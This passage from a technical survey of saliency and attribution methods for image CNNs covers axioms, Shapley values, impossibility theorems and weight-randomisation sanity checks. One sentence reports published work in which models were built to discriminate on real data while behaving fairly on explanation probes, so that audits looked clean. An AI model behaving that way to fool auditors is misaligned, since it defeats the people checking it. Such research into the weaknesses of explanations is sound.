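Each method's numbers have to be turned into a picture, and how this is done can change what a viewer concludes. Smilkov and colleagues found that taking absolute values gave clearer gradient maps on ImageNet. They reason that the sign often depends on the background. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs, although the ball matters in both. In the dataset they used for handwritten digits, the digits are always white on black, so the sign is informative and worth keeping. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the sign for photographs of the retina, showing positive values in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions were positive and the interiors negative, a pattern that absolute values would have hidden.

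A few pixels often have far larger gradients than all the others. A colour scale that includes them may make the rest of the map look almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Grad-CAM software usually sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that the highest value is 1. The rescaling makes the map for a class with a very low score as bright as the map for the highest-scoring class. Setting negative values to zero also removes information that the method computed correctly. For example, the HiResCAM map [[6, 0], [0, −4]] becomes [[1, 0], [0, 0]], so a viewer sees one bright spot at the top left and cannot tell that the bottom right cancelled two thirds of its effect.

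## Theory: what justifies a map and what has been proved impossible

The methods described so far can give different maps for the same prediction, and an ordinary trained network has no known correct map to compare them with. When Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients, they could not think of an experimental test that would show whether a strange result came from the altered image, a badly behaved network or the method itself. They started instead from axioms, properties that any reasonable map should have. Other researchers justify their maps with game theory, calculus, simple approximations or ideas about causes. All of these justifications rest on premises that can fail, and several theorems show that some common uses of maps cannot work in general.

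### Axioms

In this table, x is the photograph, x′ is the baseline and F is the network's output.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The importances of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). |
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ in one pixel and the outputs differ, that pixel gets a non-zero importance. A pixel that never affects the output gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every image get the same map. |
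| Linearity | The map for a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps. |

Completeness gives the size and sign of each importance value a meaning, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out. If the score rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the photograph, an importance of 0.2 stands for a fifth of the rise.

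The plain gradient breaks sensitivity wherever the score has stopped rising. LRP breaks implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both give the same output for every input, for example 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. But the last unit of f receives 3 and −1 from the inputs, so LRP's basic rule splits a relevance of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5. The last unit of g receives 2 and −1, and the rule gives 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. (The discrepancy depends on the treatment of the constant −1. If it takes a share of the relevance like any other contribution, both networks get 3 and −1.)

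Implementation invariance makes sense for a map that explains what function a network computes, but less sense for one that explains how the network computes it. Two networks can compute the same function with different units, and a list of important units should differ between them. *Playing the Network Backward* explains the routes through the units by design, so the axiom is a poor test of it.

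Sundararajan and colleagues also argued, citing a theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing, that only path methods satisfy all the axioms. These methods add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the photograph, and Integrated Gradients uses the straight line. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the claim is false as stated. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, so Friedman considered only paths that never turn back. A CNN's score can fall as a pixel value rises, so its maps need negative numbers, and the axioms then don't exclude paths that overshoot and return.

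Such paths can give absurd results. For example, let F = x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (½, 1), so that the score rises from 0 to ½. One path raises x₁ to 1, then raises x₂ to 1, then lowers x₁ to ½. The second step adds 1 to the score and the third subtracts ½, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets −½. These add up to ½, as completeness requires, yet x₁ appears to count against the score even though raising it never lowers the score here. The straight-line path gives each input ¼. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative importances when the score never falls as the inputs rise. However, they note that other single paths also satisfy all of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms, though none is as simple as the straight line.

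The axioms do not guarantee stability either. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which Integrated Gradients can change abruptly with the image. The earlier function max(a, b) shows how. With a = 1, b = 0.99 and a baseline of 0, a is the larger value all along the straight line from the baseline and gets all the credit. Swapping the two values gives all the credit to b.

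### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the payoff of a game among its players. For an image, the players are patches and the payoff v(S) is the network's score when only the patches in S are visible. The patches appear one at a time, each gets credit for the change it causes, and the Shapley value averages this credit over all N! possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/N!) Σ [v(patches before i, and i) − v(patches before i)]

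Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the Shapley value is popular because it is the only way to divide the whole payoff that treats interchangeable players equally, gives nothing to players who never change the payoff, and adds up correctly when two games are combined. SHAP, a widely used software package, estimates these values.

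For the earlier functions max(a, b) and min(a, b), there are only two orders to average:

| Order | max: a | max: b | min: a | min: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, then a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Under max, the first patch to appear gets the credit, and under min, the second one does. Shapley values average over the orders, which removes this difference, but someone would need to know it before covering a patch. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot show whether features duplicate one another or work together.

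Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, recover the lost information by giving pairs of features a number of their own. Each single patch gets the score it achieves alone. With only two patches, the pair gets:

v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

For max, this gives 1 to each patch and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 to the pair, because the second patch repeats what the first contributed. For min, it gives 0 to each patch and +1 to the pair. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) proves that a Shapley value divides every such interaction equally among its members. Each patch therefore gets 1 − ½ = ½ for max and 0 + ½ = ½ for min. The pair terms are hard to draw because a photograph divided into 49 squares has 1,176 pairs, and larger groups can interact too.

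Another objection is that Shapley values can conflict with a logical definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents functions for which relevant features have a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant ones have nonzero values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones.

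Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 for "boat" if it finds a hull or a sail, and that a photograph shows a hull but no sail. The hull alone makes the output 1, so the missing sail is irrelevant. If each feature is independently present half the time, the average output is ¾ when nothing is known, 1 once the hull is known and ½ once only the missing sail is known. The Shapley values are ⅜ for the hull and −⅛ for the missing sail. The −⅛ is a reasonable measure of how the missing sail changes the expected output, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which features determined this prediction.

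### Taylor expansion and local approximation

Calculus offers another justification. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x₀ by a straight line or its equivalent in many dimensions:

f(x) = f(x₀) + Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x₀) × (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) + remainder

If f(x₀) is zero and the remainder is small, the terms in the sum are importances that nearly add up to the score. Such an x₀ is hard to find. For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, expanding around 2 gives the input no importance. Expanding around ½ gives it an importance of 1.5, but the remainder is −1, as large in magnitude as the score of 1.

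Deep Taylor decomposition applies a Taylor expansion layer by layer instead of to the whole network at once. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, it justifies the LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0 but not the general αβ-rule. It therefore does not justify a map made with α = 2 and β = 1.

The axioms lead back to the same approximation. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that any complete, sensitive and linear method φ satisfies the following equation for smooth functions:

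φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

The product is a version of gradient × input, and R is the remainder of the Taylor expansion around x₀. They show that the map of the remainder is at most LdM/2 in size, where d is the number of inputs, M measures how strongly the function curves and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the function. They suggest that known faults of gradient × input might therefore carry over to every method that obeys the axioms. The bound is loose for photographs, where d is about 150,000. The proof also has to smooth the sharp bends in ReLU networks, and M grows as the smoothed function gets closer to the original. The bound is most informative for nearly linear functions, for which all these methods agree anyway.

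LIME and similar methods assume that a simple model can approximate the network near one image. The resulting explanation depends on what counts as near. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, a line fitted to inputs between 1.5 and 2.5 has a slope of 0, while one fitted to evenly spread inputs between 0 and 4 has a slope of about 0.16. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a proof by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju that there is always some neighbourhood in which such an explanation fails to match the model.

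A practical advantage of local approximation is that anyone can measure how badly it fits. With equal weights, the LIME fit for max(a, b) predicts ¼, ¾, ¾ and 1¼ for the four combinations of visible patches, when the true scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Every prediction is off by ¼, so a user who sees the errors can tell that the patches interact. LIME's maps for max and min are identical, so the user loses this evidence if the software shows only the map.

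### Necessary and sufficient causes

A causal account asks what is necessary for the output and what is sufficient. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, apply both ideas to CNNs. The causes can be image regions picked out by feature maps, or the filters of a layer. For a set of causes C, they define:

necessity(C) = (p(everything) − p(everything except C)) / p(everything)

sufficiency(C) = p(only C) / p(everything)

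Here p is the probability of the class. SUNY computes a Shapley value from each definition for every cause, weights the feature maps by these values, and draws two heatmaps, which together are more informative than one. For a photograph of a gull, the heatmaps marked the bottom wing as necessary and the head as sufficient. For a dog sled, they marked the sled as necessary and the dog as sufficient.

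But the Shapley step gives each filter identical necessity and sufficiency values, because it averages over all orders of adding or removing filters. If the filters are added one at a time and then removed in the reverse order, removing a filter lowers the score by exactly as much as adding it raised the score. The values are also identical for max and min, where every value is ½. The two filter maps can differ mainly because Xuan and colleagues first screen the filters one at a time and keep different shortlists for necessity and sufficiency. If two filters are perfect backups for each other, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score 0 for necessity in this screening and the necessity map may leave out both.

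A causal claim about a network applies only to that network, and Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing attributions with causal effects in the world. Removing the sled from a photograph may show whether this CNN's "dog sled" prediction depends on the sled, but it doesn't show whether sleds and dogs cause each other to appear in photographs.

### Every account of absence needs a baseline

Each of these frameworks compares the photograph with something else, and the choice enters each in a different place.

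| Justification | Where the choice enters |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The importances add up to a difference from the baseline's score. |
| Shapley values | The score of a few visible patches depends on what fills the others. |
| Taylor expansion | The expansion needs a reference point x₀. |
| Local approximation | The simple model has to fit altered copies of the image. |
| SUNY | Removed regions turn black, or removed filters get weights of zero. |

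No formula that satisfies completeness can avoid depending on the choice of baseline. Suppose a detector of dark objects takes the brightness x of one pixel and outputs 1 − x. For a black pixel, x = 0 and the output is 1. Because there is only one input, completeness fixes its importance at F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline. That is 0 for a black baseline, ½ for a grey one and 1 for a white one. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness without a baseline is not possible either. For example, if a network outputs 1 for every image, no pixel has any effect, so sensitivity gives every pixel zero importance, and the zeros cannot add up to 1.

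Lundstrom and colleagues list several fixes, such as averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline, or using training images as baselines. Averaging gives the black pixel in the example ½, so it is no longer invisible. But that value combines two comparisons, and nothing in the network determines how to weight them.

Choosing what replaces the hidden patches is harder for Shapley values. The replacements can come from a fixed image, from random images regardless of what is visible, or only from images that fit the visible patches. Sarpong and Commey point out that the last two options agree only if the features are independent, and neighbouring patches of a photograph are not. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between these two options a catch-22.

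Random replacements produce impossible pictures, so the map partly reflects how the network responds to images unlike any it was trained on. Slack and others, cited by Kumar and colleagues, exploited this weakness. They built models that discriminated illegally on real data but behaved differently on the artificial samples, so the explanations looked fair.

Realistic replacements need a good model of what photographs look like, and they give credit to features that the network ignores. If a patch of sea makes a boat likely in the hidden part of the picture, revealing the sea raises the expected score even if the network never uses the water. They also make the importance of one patch depend on how the software divides the others. Suppose that b is split into two patches that always look alike, so that seeing either one reveals the other. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, the importance of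 a then rises from ½ to ⅔ under min(a, b) and falls to ⅓ under max(a, b), even though the network and the photograph are the same.

### Complete and linear maps can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a map as a yes-or-no test in which someone who sees only a pixel's importance must decide whether small changes to that pixel would alter the network's output. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel's importance depends only on its own function.

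The theorem also requires a richness condition, under which the user must regard as possible any network that behaves in a given way near the photograph and continues piecewise linearly elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The baseline must also place some weight outside that neighbourhood, as a black image normally does.

The proof uses the freedom to change the function far from the photograph. For a function of one pixel, completeness fixes the importance at F(x) − F(x′), whatever the function does close to x. Suppose that the pixel's value is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. These four functions consist of straight lines between the listed points:

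| Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Importance | Responds to small changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |

An importance of 0 is compatible with both answers, and so is an importance of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any importance and any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart. Let sensitivity here mean the probability of catching a network that responds to the pixel, and specificity the probability of clearing one that does not, both in the worst case. Then:

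specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of ½. The result extends from single pixels to groups of pixels, so it applies to the search for spurious features, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Whether a complete and linear map highlights the watermark or leaves it dark, the network may or may not respond to changes in it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also covers a much simpler class of functions, *axⁿ − x*, where the coefficient *a* is drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at *x* = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. So the problem is not limited to a few contrived functions.

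Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten CNNs on each of three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range in 20 test images and checked whether the maps predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. So did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, though these three sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image experiment is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it may seem, because people look at regions, not single pixels, and one pixel rarely matters much to a CNN.

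Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, so the theorem does not show that the two are incompatible. The functions in the table above have at most three straight pieces each, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as a result about models with a great many. It contrasts the theorem with its own proof that importances for single features fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features.

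### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend fixing a concrete question and then running the network on the images that answer it. To find out whether the output reacts to a pixel, for example, change the pixel to n random values within a range δ and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. This test never accuses a network that ignores the pixel. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the pixel, the probability of catching a network that reacts is:

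1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 5% and an output change of 1%, five runs detect more than 92% of such networks. With L = 100, detecting 90% takes about 575 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary independently. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a ten-pixel watermark with L = 1, and a real watermark may have thousands of pixels.

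A narrower question can take far less computation to answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied on the presence of the watermark in the horse photographs, which took one run per edited picture. The test answered that question without covering every way of altering the watermark. A map can still help by suggesting which edit to try.

### Ranking features that always appear together

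Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result, about rankings of features that are strongly correlated. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful to a network if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the network's importance for j is higher.
- It is stable if the same ranking holds for every network in the class.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with importances adding up to the score.)

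The proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that for two features j and k, j is more important in one network of the class and k is more important in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking keeps that order for both networks, so it is unfaithful to the one in which k is more important. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the Lean proof language. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%.

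Suppose two clues, a and b, always appear together in the training photographs. One CNN computes f = a and another computes f = b. They are equally accurate, and a faithful map highlights a for the first network and b for the second. The maps differ because the networks compute different functions. Stability would require the same map for both networks, and that map would be wrong for at least one of them. In this theorem, "faithful" means only that the ranking matches the importances some method has computed, which may themselves be wrong.

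Caraker and colleagues propose averaging feature importances over at least 25 separately trained models, which gives interchangeable features equal importance. For the two CNNs, this equal importance correctly reflects that the training photographs do not determine which clue a network will learn, but it is the wrong explanation of either CNN's decision.

The Rashomon property may also be harder to establish for pixels in a CNN. Caraker and colleagues derive it for models in which any two correlated inputs can swap roles. A fully connected network allows this, but a CNN applies the same small filters across the whole image, so swapping two arbitrary pixels usually produces a function that no CNN of the same design can compute. Trained CNNs can still differ in the clues they use, but researchers have to show this case by case.

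### Rebuilding attribution from simple pieces

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They start with functions so simple that the right explanation seems obvious. With two inputs between 0 and 1, such a function equals 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. An input gets positive importance if its value lies within the rectangle's range for that input. The importance is larger if the rectangle is wide in the other direction, because the other input then has little effect on the function's value.

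Any continuous function is close to a weighted sum of many small rectangles, so linearity extends the explanation to the whole network. As the rectangles shrink, the importances become:

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy

Each input's importance is thus the average score when that input keeps its value and the other takes every possible value. For max(a, b) with a = b = 1, both patches get 1, and for min(a, b) both get ½. The method therefore distinguishes two functions that get the same Shapley values here. But it violates sensitivity, because a third patch with no effect gets ⅔ under max and ⅓ under min, much as irrelevant patches get nonzero scores in RISE.

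There is still a baseline, because averaging over every possible value amounts to filling the rest of the photograph with random noise. Taimeskhanov and Garreau allow other starting rules for the rectangles and show that some of them reproduce existing methods. The disagreement over axioms then becomes one over which starting rule to use.

Their most general result covers linear methods for which tiny changes in a network's outputs cause only tiny changes in its map. In any such method, each importance is a weighted sum of the network's scores on various images, so the remaining choice is which images to use and how to weight them. The result doesn't cover the plain gradient, because a fine ripple in the score can change the gradient a lot while barely changing any output.

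### What the theorems leave open

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies when the user knows nothing about the network beyond the map, but users often know more. For example, the last step of an ordinary ResNet is only pooling and one linear layer, which does not meet the theorem's richness condition. The theorem therefore does not undermine the guarantee that CAM and HiResCAM show how much each position in the last feature maps contributes to the logit.

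Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient correctly shows whether the output reacts to a small enough change in a pixel, though how small the change must be depends on the network. Each number in an occlusion map is the measured effect of covering one region with one particular colour, so the map is correct by construction about that effect.

None of the theorems shows that the map of a particular trained CNN is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that networks with misleading maps exist within a rich class, but note that training might favour networks whose maps are more reliable. Proofs about all possible networks cannot determine whether it does, so researchers have to test maps on the networks people actually train.

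## Experiments that alter the network and compare the maps

Researchers can test maps by altering a trained network and comparing its maps before and after. If the alteration destroys what the network learned, a faithful map should change. If the alteration leaves the network's behavior the same, it should not allow someone to change the map at will. Researchers can check both expectations without knowing the correct map.

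### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed maps for trained networks, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again for the same images. If the two maps of an image look alike, they cannot show what the network learned in training, because the random weights contain none of it.

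Their main version, cascading randomisation, starts at the layer that produces the logits and works down until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, this took 17 steps. In another version they randomised one layer at a time and left the others alone, to see which layers each map depends on. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Four measures of similarity compared the maps:

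| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with signs | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive |
| Rank correlation of absolute values | The order of the pixels by size, ignoring signs |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | The averages and patterns in small patches of the two maps |
| Correlation of gradient histograms (HOG) | The directions of the edges in the two maps |

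Identical maps score 1 on all four measures. When Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, the average score on each measure was within 0.005 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights became random. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps showed no change in any network, but this result was partly a mistake. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code had kept both kinds of map identical when the early layers became random. Their own tests on VGG-16 supported the rest of the finding, since Guided Backpropagation gave the same map whether the last layer was trained or random.

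Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several steps, and the measures that ignore signs or compare shapes stayed high. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which puts the photograph itself into the map. Suppose four pixels have the values 1, 1, 0 and 0:

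| | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 3, −2, 1, 4 | 3, −2, 0, 0 |
| Random network | −1, 2, −3, 1 | −1, 2, 0, 0 |

Both maps highlight the same two pixels, but with opposite signs. Someone who looks only at absolute values would think that the explanation had not changed. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, 2021) removed the multiplication from Integrated Gradients. On an Inception network, this roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly had also shown that the unmodified method passes the test if the tester keeps the signs.

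### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans labelled with diagnoses. If the map stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, it cannot explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

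The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the signs changed but the digit remained clearly visible. This is hard to avoid on MNIST because the black background pixels have a value of zero, so multiplying by the input removes the background from these maps.

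The shuffled-label test is hard to interpret because a network that memorises shuffled labels still has to tell the images apart, and MNIST images differ only in their handwritten digits. A map that highlights the digit could therefore be correct for both this network and one trained on the true labels.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already proved that Guided Backpropagation roughly reproduces the input image in a simple CNN with many random filters, whichever class it is meant to explain.

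A patch of two pixels shows how this happens. Let the patch be (1, 0) and the filters (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). The first two filters respond with 0.8 and the other two with −0.8, so the ReLU switches the last two off. The backward pass adds up the remaining filters, each multiplied by its weight for the class:

| Weights of the two active filters | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
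|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1.6, 0) | (1.6, 0) |
| 1 and −1 | (0, 1.2) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| −1 and 1 | (0, −1.2) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| −1 and −1 | (−1.6, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) |

Every active filter has a positive dot product with the image patch, because the ReLU outputs zero for the others. Guided Backpropagation only adds active filters, so over many of them the components perpendicular to the patch cancel and a copy of the patch remains. The plain gradient subtracts as many active filters as it adds, which leaves noise.

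Because a CNN's filters are small, a few hundred random ones are enough to reconstruct the patch they cover. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a random CNN with 256 filters gave a recognisable picture of a cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a shrunken image, the fully connected network did worse than a CNN with 64 filters. The deconvnet also gave noise until Nie and colleagues added max pooling, which made it behave much like Guided Backpropagation.

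Training changes the Guided Backpropagation map somewhat. In a random VGG-16 the map reproduced every detail of the photograph, but in the trained network much of the background disappeared, because the learned filters respond only to edges and certain other patterns. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised only the fully connected layers after them, the map hardly changed. So Guided Backpropagation depends on what the convolutional layers have learned, but hardly at all on how the network chooses between classes. Their explanation for trained networks is less secure than their proof for random ones. It relies on two units in the first fully connected layer having similar histograms of weights, but units with the same histogram can have their weights arranged quite differently.

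### Why many LRP maps look the same for every class

Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods that modify the backward pass, and only DeepLIFT passed the randomisation test. Some versions of LRP fail for a different reason from Guided Backpropagation. With α = 1 and β = 0, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in non-negative shares. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other. If class A starts with all its relevance on the left unit and class B with all of it on the right, the difference between them halves at each layer, so after many layers their maps are almost identical.

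| Layers passed | Class A (left, right) | Class B (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.516, 0.484 | 0.484, 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 |

After ten layers, the two classes have practically the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long chain of non-negative matrices generally produces the same pattern whatever enters at the top, with only the overall brightness varying. On VGG-16, this version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. Over 200 images, the SSIM between the maps for the correct class and a random class was close to 1 for the methods that failed and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

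Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passed a share of 1.5 to the unit below it and −0.5 to the other, class A would go from (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) and then to (2.5, −1.5), moving further from class B at every layer. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image, lets positive and negative relevance affect each other in a similar way. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too, as their theory predicted. But LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, which also uses negative shares, still lost the differences between classes, and values of α and β large enough to preserve them gave noisy maps.

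Many people use the ε-rule for the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule for the convolutional ones, as in the tissue classifier described earlier. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights did change the maps this combination produced, but mostly by making whole areas brighter or dimmer while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a single explanation for both families. They prove that Guided Backpropagation, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, and related methods all approximately recover the input in a random network with one hidden layer. These methods discard negative terms during the backward pass, which brings the result closer to the image. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show the input information used in the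 decision, rather than a score for each pixel. This may fairly describe what passes through the convolutional filters, but the proof applies to a network with random weights, which has no learned decision to explain.

### When a failed test is not the map's fault

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains nothing but one digit, so the correct map may well highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. ImageNet photographs also tend to have a single object in the middle.

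They therefore built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, a CNN had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image showed a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. They also put two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the one from a particular group of classes. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation's maps for the trained network highlighted the relevant object and clearly differed from its maps for the random network. The same was true of the plain gradient, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

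This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation does not depend on the network at all, but it does not answer Nie and Sixt's criticism. If a network's task never requires the baboon, the network can learn convolutional filters that block it, and Guided Backpropagation would then leave it out of the map. The method could still give the same map for every class.

The result also depends on the network's architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested networks that draw boxes around objects, and scored by eye how much the maps changed when they randomized the weights. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and returns the gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the random network produced a checkerboard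 pattern that kept the maps similar.

Binder and colleagues criticise randomising layers from the top down because it leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, the patch cannot affect the output, whatever the random weights above them. A faithful map should therefore leave the patch dark both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is three times as strong as another group of the same size, and the next layer's weights are random. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 10% chance of contributing more.

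In a ResNet, part of the signal travels around each block through a skip connection. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34 and found that the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map hardly changed either, which was correct because the network was still doing much the same thing. A method whose map changed completely would have scored better on the randomisation test but described the network less accurately.

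### Noise scores best

The similarity measures cause a further problem, because they reward noise. Ignoring small constants, SSIM compares the patterns in two patches by the ratio

2 × covariance / (variance of map A + variance of map B)

If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the ratio is 0.5. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0, so their ratio is also about 0, the best possible result. Binder and colleagues point out that the gradient of a deep ReLU network resembles noise, which may partly explain why it does well. They also compared the methods by blurring the regions ranked highest in each map and recording the network's output. This nearly reversed the order, with Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP doing better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. They conclude that the randomisation test can be used to check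 whether the weights affect a map, but not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their "smooth" version averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of each image before making the comparison, and randomises the network from the bottom up. The gradient methods did worse than before, as Binder and colleagues would expect, and the methods with a modified backward pass hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

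Their "efficient" version compares only the complexity of the maps before and after all the weights become random:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

They measure complexity by sorting a map's values into bins and computing the entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. Pure noise is equally complex for the trained and the random network, so it scores about 0 and no longer gets the best score. But the bins don't record position, so the score would also be 0 if the highlighted pixels moved from the bird to the sky and kept their values. The test also assumes that a faithful map is more complex for a random network than for a trained one, which seems reasonable but may not hold for every architecture.

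### What a pass is worth

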